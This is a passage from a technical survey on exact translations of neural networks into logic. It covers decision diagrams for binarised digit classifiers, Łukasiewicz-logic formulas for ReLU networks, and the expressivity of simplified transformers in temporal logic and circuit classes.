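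One of Monke and colleagues' tests shows how a difference in definition can look like an error. They trained a network on the function 4a + b + 0.001c, and RENTT recovered the coefficient 4 for a. A method called Shapley effects gave a score of 0.057 for a and 0.0034 for b, and they concluded that Shapley effects exaggerate the most important input. But Shapley effects divide the output's variance among the inputs. If the inputs are independent and vary equally, each one's share is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so a should score 16 times as much as b, which is close to the measured ratio of about 17.

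In another test, Monke and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to each network and to its tree. On most of the classification tasks, the two sets of scores differed widely, in some cases by more than twice their typical size. They conclude that these methods depend on how a model is implemented. However, LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so if two models agree on every query, their scores can differ only through random sampling. The scores may have differed because both methods query altered inputs, and the pruned trees are guaranteed to match the networks only on activation patterns from the data. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance has several meanings and that such comparisons can favour the meaning a researcher has chosen.

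### Groups of regions as units of meaning

A coefficient is useful to a reader if its input has a meaning, as blood pressure does and a single pixel doesn't. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, therefore look for meaning in the hidden layers. One layer's outputs are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the later neurons divide the space of those outputs into linear regions, or polytopes.

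Researchers more often look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions don't capture scale, which can also affect the network's answer. Multiplying all the outputs of a layer by the same positive number keeps their direction the same but can switch later neurons on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled a layer's outputs for a photograph of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah.

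Single regions are far too numerous to serve as units of meaning, so Black and colleagues propose groups of neighbouring ones. Two regions that share a side differ in the state of one neuron, and unless that neuron has unusually large weights, their formulas are similar. From this they derive three predictions:

- **A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions that have one meaning each.** They clustered the activations of InceptionV1 and of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. When they clustered only the on/off patterns of neurons in GPT-2 Small, they again found groups with similar meanings. But Black and colleagues expect this of any method that groups nearby activations or patterns. Many of the directions they extracted with a standard technique also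 had a single meaning. The result fits the prediction without showing that the boundaries between regions matter.
- **Boundaries are denser between different classes than within one.** They counted the neurons whose state differs between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was slightly but clearly higher for images of different classes, and the difference grew towards the output. An untrained network showed no such pattern.
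- **When someone scales a layer's outputs, the answer changes where boundaries are dense.** This held only in part. Scaling the outputs down led through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to zero. Scaling them up also changed the answer, but in places with few boundaries.

For language models, the lens isn't an exact translation. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so its regions don't have sharp boundaries, and Black and colleagues leave open how to treat attention, which multiplies activations from different positions in the text. They are also unsure whether the approach's benefits justify replacing directions that hold everywhere with directions that hold only locally. Another drawback is that clustering assigns each activation to exactly one group, although a single image can show a dog, a ball and a lawn. Black and colleagues suggest looking for several overlapping features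 within the activation patterns instead.

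## How does a network become a logic circuit or a logical formula?

A network whose inputs can only be 0 or 1, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, has a finite number of possible inputs. A table listing the output for each one is an exact translation of the network, but with 256 pixels it would have 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷. A Boolean circuit, which computes a true/false function with AND, OR and NOT gates, can often describe the same network in far less space. Formulas in another kind of logic, in which a statement can be partly true, can similarly describe ReLU networks whose inputs range from 0 to 1.

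### A neuron as a true/false function

Suppose each neuron uses a step function instead of ReLU, so it outputs 1 if its pre-activation is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the network's inputs are all 0 or 1, then so are the inputs and outputs of every neuron. If we read 1 as true and 0 as false, each neuron computes a true/false function, and so does the whole network. Such a neuron is called a threshold gate because it outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value.

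Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The weighted sum has eight possible values:

| | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| C = 1 | −1.05 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.05 |

If C is 0, the sum reaches 0.52 as soon as A or B is 1. If C is 1, both A and B have to be 1. The neuron therefore computes

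(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B),

which is true when at least two of A, B and "not C" are true. The formula contains no weights, because their exact sizes don't matter here. A neuron with the weights 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold 1 computes the same function.

### Decision diagrams for single neurons

Going through every case takes twice as long with each additional input. An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, can avoid much of this work. It is a flowchart that tests one input at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. Unlike the branches of a decision tree, its branches can rejoin. For the neuron above, we can test A first and then B:

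- If both are 1, the output is 1.
- If both are 0, the output is 0.
- If only one of them is 1, the diagram tests C, and the output is 1 if C is 0.

The diagram has four tests, one for A, two for B and one for C, while a full tree would have seven.

Chan and Darwiche published an algorithm in 2003 that finds the branches to join. Fixing some of a neuron's inputs leaves a smaller neuron with a different threshold. With A = 1 and B = 0, the condition becomes −1.05C ≥ −0.63. With A = 0 and B = 1, it becomes −1.05C ≥ −0.43. Both conditions hold exactly when C is 0, so the two branches can share a single test.

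The same idea limits the size of the diagram. After i tests there are at most 2ⁱ branches. The other n − i inputs have at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different weighted sums. Changing the threshold changes the function only when it passes one of these sums, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 different functions can remain. The smaller of the two limits is largest about halfway through the inputs, so the whole diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. That is about a thousand for 20 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 256.

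A second bound applies if the weights and the threshold are integers. Let W be the sum of their absolute values. Every remaining threshold is then an integer, and only about 2W values matter at each level of the diagram, so the diagram has on the order of nW nodes. With the weights 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold 1, W is 4. If we instead multiply the original numbers by 100 to make them integers, the weights are 115, 95 and −105, the threshold is 52, and W is 367. Each further digit of precision multiplies W by ten, so the bound is useful only if the weights have few digits. Compiling a neuron with arbitrary weights is NP-hard.

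Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate on test images with weights cut to one digit, and 98.6% accurate with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten runs exceeded the available memory. Cutting the digits can change a neuron's outputs, so each diagram is an exact translation of the neuron with shortened weights, but not necessarily of the original.

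### Why the network is harder than its neurons

We get a circuit for the whole network by connecting the circuits of its neurons the same way the neurons are connected. The result is exact, and its size is the sum of the sizes of the neurons' circuits. But it may be hard to analyse, even if each neuron's circuit is easy to analyse.

Suppose one neuron computes "A and B", another computes "C and not A", and the output neuron outputs 1 only if both of them do. Each of the first two neurons can output 1, but the network never does, because A would have to be both true and false. Checking one neuron at a time misses this conflict. In a large network many neurons share inputs, and finding an input that makes the output 1 is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete in general.

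A tractable circuit has a restricted form that makes such questions easy. In *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, Darwiche (2022) describes several restrictions for circuits in which NOT applies only to the inputs. Two of them are:

- Decomposability: the parts that feed an AND gate have no variables in common. The gate can then output 1 exactly when each of its parts can, so a single pass through the circuit decides whether any input makes the output 1.
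- Determinism: for any input, at most one of the parts that feed an OR gate is 1. In a circuit that is also decomposable, a program can count the inputs that make the output 1 by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates.

Counting in a single pass also requires all the parts that feed the same OR gate to contain the same variables. A program can enforce this in quadratic time.

In the formula for Shi and colleagues' neuron, "A or B" isn't deterministic, because A and B can both be true. We can replace it with "A or (B and not A)". With C = 0, "A" is true for two inputs, since B can be anything, and "B and not A" is true for one. With C = 1, only A = B = 1 makes the formula true. The formula is therefore true for 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 of the eight inputs, as in the table.

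A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, meets stricter versions of both conditions. Its OR gates have the form

(p₁ and s₁) or (p₂ and s₂) or …,

where exactly one of the p's is true for any input, and the gate passes on the value of the matching s. A fixed tree of variables determines which variables the p's and the s's can use. An OBDD is the special case in which each gate has only two p's, a variable and its negation. For some functions, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD.

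SDDs are convenient for compiling networks because a program can combine two of them with AND or OR into another SDD in time proportional to the product of their sizes. The compiler starts with the network's inputs and works through the circuit gate by gate. Each step takes polynomial time, but the sizes can multiply from one step to the next, so the final SDD can be exponentially larger than the network.

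### Digit classifiers as circuits

Shi and colleagues compiled networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images. Each network has a layer of 49 neurons, a layer of nine and one output neuron. They trained the networks with a smooth S-shaped activation function, then replaced it with a step function. The SDDs are exact translations of these step-function networks.

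One network told 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Shi and colleagues used the SDD to find the smallest set of pixels in a single image that guarantees the network's output. For one image of a 0, keeping three pixels white guarantees the output "0", whatever the other 253 pixels are. When they filled in the other 253 to look like a 1, the network still output "0". They concluded that it had learned which pixels best separate the training images, and not the concept of a 0 or a 1. They also found that the network's output never depends on one of the nine neurons in the second layer. Proving that an input to a neuron has no effect is NP-hard in general but takes linear time in an SDD.

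They then trained two networks, Net 1 and Net 2, to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. The networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. An image's robustness is the smallest number of pixels we must flip to change the network's answer.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Mean robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
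| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Mean robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The mean robustness is taken over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, too many for any program to process one by one. Shi and colleagues' algorithm starts with the set of all images that get a certain label. It keeps only those that stay in the set whichever single pixel is flipped, so the remaining images have a robustness of at least 2. Repeating the step leaves those with a robustness of at least 3, and so on. The SDD makes it possible to count the images at each stage.

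We can do the same by hand for the neuron with inputs A, B and C. Four of the eight input combinations give an output of 1. One of them, A = B = 1 and C = 0, keeps that output after any single flip and has a robustness of 2. The other three have a robustness of 1. The four combinations with an output of 0 follow the same pattern, so the mean robustness is 10/8 = 1.25.

Almost none of the 2²⁵⁶ images look like digits, so the mean over all of them is a poor measure of how robust the networks are on real digits. On the test images Net 1 is still more robust, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of more than three.

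Shi and colleagues compiled the digit networks, which have 256 inputs, but no neuron in them has more than nine, and they used the older algorithm, which keeps the weights exact. They tested the faster algorithm only on single neurons with shortened weights. Neither experiment shows that a network with several layers of 256-input neurons would have a manageable SDD. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one Shi and colleagues make, which is that the bound for integer weights makes it possible to compile neural networks with hundreds of inputs. Darwiche (2023) repeats their claim in *Logic for Explainable AI*.

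### Binarised networks and networks of gates

Finding the robustness of one image doesn't require the tractable circuit needed to count all the images with a certain robustness. Instead, we can write the network as a formula in conjunctive normal form, an AND of many ORs, and give it to a satisfiability solver. This works especially well for binarised networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or 1. The product of a weight and an input is then 1 if they are equal and −1 if they aren't, so computing a neuron's output only requires counting the inputs that equal their weights.

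Take a neuron with the weights 1, −1 and 1 and no bias, and read an input of 1 as true and −1 as false. It is on when at least two of its inputs agree with their weights, which means that

(A or not B) and (A or C) and (C or not B)

is true. For a neuron with many inputs, a direct list of such clauses would be far too long. Encodings therefore add variables for partial counts, much as a person might keep a running tally.

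To test robustness, Shi and colleagues propose combining an encoding of this kind, based on 2018 work by Narodytska and colleagues, with a formula that is true only for inputs that differ from the original image in at most k pixels. If no input satisfies this formula and also gets a different label, then flipping k or fewer pixels never changes the label. Repeating the test for different values of k gives the image's exact robustness.

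Deciding whether one image has a given robustness is coNP-complete, while computing the mean robustness over all images is at least as hard as a counting problem. Shi and colleagues therefore expect satisfiability solvers to handle larger networks and compiled circuits to answer more kinds of questions. According to Darwiche, most work on binarised networks aims to verify them rather than explain their decisions.

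Training can also choose the gates directly. In the logic-gate networks that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, each neuron has two inputs, and training selects one of the 16 possible true/false functions of them. The finished network is already a Boolean circuit, so it needs no translation. But its gates can share inputs, so the circuit isn't necessarily tractable, and satisfiability questions about it can be as hard as for any other circuit.

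### Truth values between 0 and 1

Ordinary logic can't describe a ReLU network whose inputs take every value between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic can, because it allows all of these values as degrees of truth. Its basic operations are:

- NOT: ¬x = 1 − x
- OR: x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- AND: x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the usual operations. For values in between, they can give surprising results, such as 0.6 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.2 and 0.6 ⊕ 0.6 = 1. The logic also has a weaker AND, min(x, y), which gives 0.6 for the same two values. We can build it from the other operations as y ⊙ ¬(y ⊙ ¬x).

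All three basic operations are continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients. Combining them preserves these properties, so every formula describes a function of this kind. McNaughton proved the converse, that every function of this kind from the unit cube, where all inputs lie between 0 and 1, to the interval from 0 to 1 has a formula. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) dates his proof to 1951. The function x/2 has no formula because its coefficient isn't an integer, and a step function has none because it jumps.

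On the unit square, the example network's six neurons together compute minus the smaller of x and y. Changing the sign gives min(x, y), which is the weaker AND of x and y.

### Extracting the formula

Here we found the meaning by simplifying the network first. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that works directly from the neurons. It applies to ReLU networks with integer weights and biases whose output stays between 0 and 1 on the unit cube. It uses a clipped ReLU, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which never exceeds 1. For the example network with its sign changed, the steps are as follows:

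1. Replace each ReLU with clipped ones. If a pre-activation never exceeds 1, one is enough. If it can reach 3, the sum σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) gives the same result as ReLU. Neurons that are always off disappear, which removes h3 and g3. The other four neurons need one clipped ReLU each.
2. Turn each clipped neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time, with the rule σ(f + y) = (σ(f) ⊕ y) ⊙ σ(f + 1). For g1, which now computes σ(y − x), the rule gives (σ(−x) ⊕ y) ⊙ σ(1 − x). Since σ(−x) is 0 and σ(1 − x) is ¬x, this simplifies to y ⊙ ¬x, or "y and not x".
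3. Insert the formulas of earlier neurons into those of later ones. The output neuron computes σ(g2 − g1), which becomes g2 ⊙ ¬g1. With g2 = y and g1 = y ⊙ ¬x, the result is y ⊙ ¬(y ⊙ ¬x).

In words, this formula for the weaker AND is "y, and not (y without x)", which is equivalent to "x and y". A reader can easily recognise such an equivalence when a formula has three variables, but not when it has thousands.

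Trained networks rarely have integer weights, so translating them requires an extension of the logic. One extension adds division by whole numbers, and another adds multiplication by any constant between 0 and 1. For example, the clipped neuron σ(x/2 + y/2 − 1/2) becomes half of x ⊙ y. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) credits the links between these logics and neural networks to Amato, Di Nola and Gerla for rational weights, and to Di Nola, Gerla and Leustean for real weights.

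For fractional weights, Zhang and Bölcskei split each neuron into s neurons with integer weights, where s is the least common multiple of the denominators. With two decimal places, s can be as high as 100. The version for real numbers avoids the split but puts the constants into the formula. The formula for Shi and colleagues' neuron didn't need its weights because only eight inputs mattered. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its weights, so its formula has to preserve the numbers in some form, which makes it harder to read.

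### When two networks compute the same function

Different networks can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer makes no difference to the output, as long as each one keeps its connections. Other changes affect several layers at once. For example,

y − max(0, y − x) and x − max(0, x − y)

both equal min(x, y), although they subtract different neurons from different inputs. The corresponding formulas are y ⊙ ¬(y ⊙ ¬x) and x ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ ¬y). One of the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, in a slightly different notation, states that these two are equal.

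In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove that two ReLU networks with integer weights and biases and outputs between 0 and 1 compute the same function on the unit cube if and only if one network's formula can be turned into the other's by applying the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic a finite number of times. The result excludes certain degenerate networks. Fractional and real weights require the axioms of the extended logics.

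The proof rests on a theorem by Chang, which states that if two Łukasiewicz formulas have the same truth value for all inputs, the axioms are enough to derive one from the other. Zhang and Bölcskei extract a formula from each network, apply Chang's theorem, and show how to rebuild a network from its formula. They store each formula as a layered graph so that rebuilding recovers the original network exactly. Each axiom then describes a way to change a network without changing its function. The rule x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x corresponds to reordering neurons. The rule x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z corresponds to

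max(0, x + max(0, y + z − 1) − 1) = max(0, max(0, x + y − 1) + z − 1),

which rearranges neurons across layers. The formulas in the middle of a derivation don't always correspond to networks of the required kind.

Zhang and Bölcskei compare their approach with Shannon's use of Boolean algebra to simplify switching circuits. Their theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that it is short. Stargalla and colleagues showed that, for unrestricted inputs, deciding whether two networks with at least two hidden layers are equivalent is coNP-complete. If a derivation of polynomial size always existed, every equivalence would have a proof we could check quickly, and NP would equal coNP, which few computer scientists expect.

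### How long the formulas become

Extraction can lengthen a formula in two ways. Removing one unit of weight turns one neuron into two smaller ones, so if the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of its variables. Inserting earlier formulas into later ones then copies each earlier formula in full wherever the variable it replaces appears.

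The function t, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, shows the effect of copying. Its formula is

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x),

with four occurrences of x. If we apply t to its own output, each x becomes another copy of the whole formula, so there are 16 occurrences. Ten applications give 4¹⁰, or about a million, for a function with 1,024 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same function, but its formula is much longer. Zhang and Bölcskei show that its length grows in proportion to 2^(2^(s+1)) for s applications of t. With s = 3, this expression is 65,536, while the formula from the deep network has 64 occurrences of x. Both networks compute the same function, so the difference comes entirely from how they are built.

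In other experiments, Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, turned them into deep networks and then extracted formulas from the networks. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. This tests the algorithm well, but these networks were built from short formulas, and a trained network may have no short formula.

*A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids the copying by naming intermediate results. Its translation consists of one formula and a set of side conditions that must all be completely true. For example, adding up 1,000 copies of a statement normally means writing it 1,000 times. With side conditions, ten new variables are enough, because we can define one for two copies, another for four, and so on, and then combine the ones we need.

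Side conditions also make fractions possible without a new division operation. To represent x/3, we introduce variables u and z and require that

- u equals ¬(u ⊕ u)
- z ⊕ z ⊕ z equals x
- z is at most u

The first condition holds only when u = 1/3. The second forces z to be x/3 unless x is 1, in which case any z of at least 1/3 satisfies it. The third rules out values of z above 1/3.

Preto and Finger use this method to translate any ReLU network that has rational weights, inputs between 0 and 1 and a clipped output. The translation takes polynomial time, and the result has polynomial size. An earlier algorithm of theirs, which first listed the network's linear pieces, could take exponential time and didn't guarantee an exact result. On randomly generated networks, the new method performed much better than both that algorithm and an adapted version of Zhang and Bölcskei's.

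Verification remains NP-hard even when the translation is small. Preto and Finger acknowledge that the result may not be readable, and they see formal verification as its more immediate use. The side conditions describe the network neuron by neuron, so a reader faces much the same structure in a different notation.

Some methods produce short rules by giving up exactness. *From MLPs to Logic*, by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then turns the tree into logical rules. The paper describes this as an "exact translation" of the network, but later explains that only the step from the tree to the rules is exact. On a breast cancer data set, the tree gave 14 rules, which were right in 89% of the test cases, while the network was right in 94%, so the rules and the network must disagree in at least 5% of the cases.

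## Can a transformer be written as a logical formula?

The networks in the last section have a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer reads texts of any length. A formula for it must therefore be able to refer to positions in a text, as in "some earlier symbol is an a". Several logics can do this, and theorists have found matching logics for some simplified kinds of transformer. Which logic matches depends on how the transformer computes attention and how precisely it stores numbers.

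### Simplified transformers

Theorists usually study a transformer as a recogniser, which takes a string of symbols and outputs yes or no. A language model then corresponds to a family of recognisers, one for each token it could output next.

Softmax attention, the kind that language models use, gives every visible position some weight. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes two simpler versions. Unique hard attention copies the vector at the position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost. Average hard attention takes the mean of the vectors at all positions that share the highest score.

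At fixed precision, every number has a constant number of bits, as on real hardware. At logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length n, which is enough to count up to n. Equal attention to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at fixed precision once n is large enough.

Many of the results also assume that the transformer uses strict masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions, and that it has no position encodings, the numbers that represent each token's place in the sequence.

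### Logics and circuits for strings

A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false at each position of a string. The formula "a" is true wherever the symbol is an a. Longer formulas use AND, OR, NOT and the operators "since" and "until". "φ since ψ" means that ψ holds at some earlier position and φ holds everywhere in between. "φ until ψ" means the same for a later position. "Previously ψ" means only that ψ holds at some earlier position. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an example formula for the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on. The formula requires the last symbol to be b, every b to come right after an a, and every a except one at the start to come right after a b.

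First-order logic over strings uses variables for positions. It can express that there are positions x < y < z with an a at x, a b at y and a c at z. It describes exactly the same sets of strings as linear temporal logic. Neither can express that the number of a's is even, or that a string has more a's than b's. Adding a majority quantifier, which means "for more than half of all positions", makes the second property expressible.

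Circuits give another way to classify transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines two classes in which each input length has its own Boolean circuit. The circuits grow polynomially with the input length, but their depth, the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, stays below a constant. AC⁰ allows NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. To turn a transformer into such a circuit, we build a small circuit for each operation in each layer and connect them. The depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed. Averaging n numbers at logarithmic precision requires majority gates, while unique hard attention can be computed without them.

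Three other works find exact matches. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) treats softmax attention at fixed precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a logic that can compare counts, as in "at least as many a's as b's so far". *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) appends blank tokens to the text as working space. With nᵏ blanks, a transformer can give each possible choice of k positions its own token, which lets it evaluate a formula with k variables, one level per layer.

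| Attention | Precision | Further assumptions | Logic or class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Unlimited | Strict masking, no position encodings | Exactly linear temporal logic | Lin and Barcelo |
| Unique hard | Unlimited | Any position encodings | Inside AC⁰, but not all of it | Lin and Barcelo |
| Softmax | Fixed | Strict masking, no position encodings | Exactly temporal logic with "previously" as its only operator | Li and Cotterell |
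| Softmax | Fixed outside attention, logarithmic inside | No position encodings | Exactly C-RASP | Yang and colleagues |
| Softmax or average hard | Logarithmic | None on masking | Inside TC⁰ | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Average hard | Logarithmic | Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Merrill and Sabharwal |

### A translation by hand

A very small transformer shows how the translation by Bergsträßer and colleagues works. It reads strings of a's and b's and stores one number at each position:

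1. The embedding turns a into 1 and b into 0.
2. Unique hard attention gives each earlier position its own number as a score and copies the number with the highest score, taking the most recent position in a tie. If there is no earlier position, it copies 0. The layer then adds the copied number to the current one and subtracts 1.
3. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

The transformer accepts a string if the number at the last position is positive. For the string baba, it computes:

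| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | b | a | b | a |
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After attention | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translation has one formula for each combination of layer and value, and that formula is true exactly where the layer outputs that value. For the embedding, the formula for the value 1 is "a", and the formula for 0 is "b".

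After attention, the number is 1 only if the position held a 1 and copied a 1. In general, attention copies a certain value if some earlier position has it, all positions since then have lower scores, and no position before it has a higher one. Here, b's score lower than a's and nothing scores higher than an a, so the formula for copying a 1 is "b since a". The formula for "the number is 1" is therefore

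a and (b since a),

which simplifies to "a and previously a". By the same rule, the number is −1 where "b and not previously a" is true. It is 0 where "(a and not previously a) or (b and previously a)" is true.

ReLU leaves the formula for 1 unchanged and joins the formulas for 0 and −1 with an OR. The transformer accepts a string if the formula for 1 is true at the last position, so it accepts exactly the strings that end in `a` and contain another `a` earlier.

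The formula contains no scores, because the translation compares the scores of all possible values in advance and uses the result only to decide which formulas to combine. This requires a finite list of values, which unique hard attention guarantees even if the weights are arbitrary fractions, because it copies vectors without averaging them. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the number of bits per value is polynomial in the size of the transformer, however long the text is.

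The formulas grow because real transformers store a vector at each position. If each of R coordinates can take F values, there are Fᴿ possible vectors. For example, a vector of 100 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values. The attention rule goes through every pair of possible vectors. Each formula contains copies of formulas from the layer below, so the lengths multiply from layer to layer. The final length is roughly F raised to a power proportional to R times the number of layers.

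### Softmax at fixed precision

Softmax attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions, and a formula of fixed length can't list them all. Li and Cotterell use rounding to solve this problem. The denominator of softmax is a sum of non-negative terms, so its rounded running total never falls. That total has only finitely many possible values, so it can change only a limited number of times. In the weighted average of the value vectors, the weights add up to about one and very small weights round to zero. Only a limited number of positions can therefore have a nonzero weight, and a formula can describe their contributions.

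The same rounding also causes errors when we build a transformer from a formula. To compute "previously ψ", a transformer can attend equally to all earlier positions where ψ holds, but if there are too many, every weight rounds to zero and the answer is wrong. Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to positions where ψ holds and where the first layer correctly found an earlier ψ. There can't be many of these, because the first layer fails once ψ holds at too many earlier positions. "Previously ψ" is true if either layer finds an earlier ψ.

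The resulting logic is weak. It can express that the first symbol is an a, but not that the last one is, because it has no operator for the most recent position. To see whether the same limits appear in practice, Li and Cotterell trained transformers of this kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per language. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages the logic can express, but no run did on any of the seven it can't. The best run at telling even counts from odd ones got 52%. An older kind of recurrent network learned all 12 languages perfectly.

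The strings in this test were short enough for 32-bit numbers to represent a nonzero weight for every earlier position, so rounding to zero can't explain the failures. A large enough fixed-precision transformer could in principle handle all strings of up to 500 symbols in any of these languages. The experiment therefore shows what training tends to find, while the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length.

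### Why some formulas have to be enormous

The translation for unique hard attention produces a formula at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description. With an earlier method, the increase in length could be doubly exponential. Bergsträßer and colleagues use transformers that count to prove that an exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable.

One of their examples accepts strings such as

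0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#,

in which a four-bit number increases by one from block to block. At each #, attention finds the most recent earlier #, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. With N bits, the transformer's size is only polynomial in N, but the string has 2ᴺ blocks.

Now let the number return to zero after the last block and start again. The text then consists of rows with 2ᴺ numbered cells each. From any cell, attention can find the same cell in the previous row, by looking for the most recent block with the same number. This lets the transformer compare consecutive rows cell by cell. If each cell holds a 0 or a 1, a row is itself a binary number with 2ᴺ digits, and the transformer can require every row to be one larger than the row before. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^(2ᴺ) rows. With N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ rows. (The actual proof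 encodes the steps of a counting machine as tiles whose edges must match.)

Every string that such a transformer accepts is at least this long. But if a formula of temporal logic accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's length. An equivalent formula must therefore be exponentially longer than the transformer. The gap is larger for a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs a number of states doubly exponential in the transformer's size.

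Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer accepts any string at all, or whether two transformers accept the same strings. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, whereas ruling one out for verifying ReLU networks, which is NP-hard, requires the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

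These are worst cases. The proof needs transformers that contain large counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't contain them. The problem is already easier with strict masking and ties broken to the left. The formula then needs only "previously", and deciding whether the transformer accepts any string takes at most nondeterministic exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether training finds such compact solutions as mixed. A language model's context window is also too small for a text with 10³⁰⁸ rows.

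### Precision decides what we can check

At fixed precision, questions about all strings have computable answers. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that if two fixed-precision softmax transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all longer ones too. They write the difference between the two models as a formula with "previously", which they turn into an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If the models disagree at all, they disagree on some string no longer than the longest path through this automaton. The length of that path is bounded by the smaller of two limits, one exponential in the width of an attention head and the other exponential in the number of layers plus the number of symbols. Language models typically have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so nobody could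 check every string up to that length for one.

If precision inside attention grows with the length of the text, no algorithm can answer such questions in general. Yang and colleagues prove this for C-RASP formulas of depth two, and therefore for transformers with two layers. They encode equations over the whole numbers, such as x · y = z, as formulas about how often each symbol appears. Some string satisfies the formula exactly when the equations have a solution. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem established that no algorithm can decide for all such equations whether they have a solution.

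### Belonging to a class and having a readable formula

Certain transformers lie in TC⁰ whatever their weights. This result can rule out tasks for a whole architecture, but it doesn't distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

It also covers only models that answer at once, whereas language models often write intermediate steps and then read them as part of the text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, average-hard-attention transformers that write polynomially many steps, at logarithmic precision, can recognise exactly the languages that a computer can decide in polynomial time. This class includes nearly every yes-or-no task for which we have a practical algorithm, so we learn very little about a model from knowing that it belongs to the class.

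We can instead write out the circuit of one particular model. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 70 billion multiplications for each token, and a circuit for one 16-bit multiplication has about a thousand gates. The circuit for one token therefore has roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ gates, not counting attention's comparisons between tokens. A program could generate this circuit, which would fill about a petabyte at 16 bytes per gate. The circuit would be exact if it rounded every number as the model does, and in the same order, but reading it at one gate per second would take about two million years.

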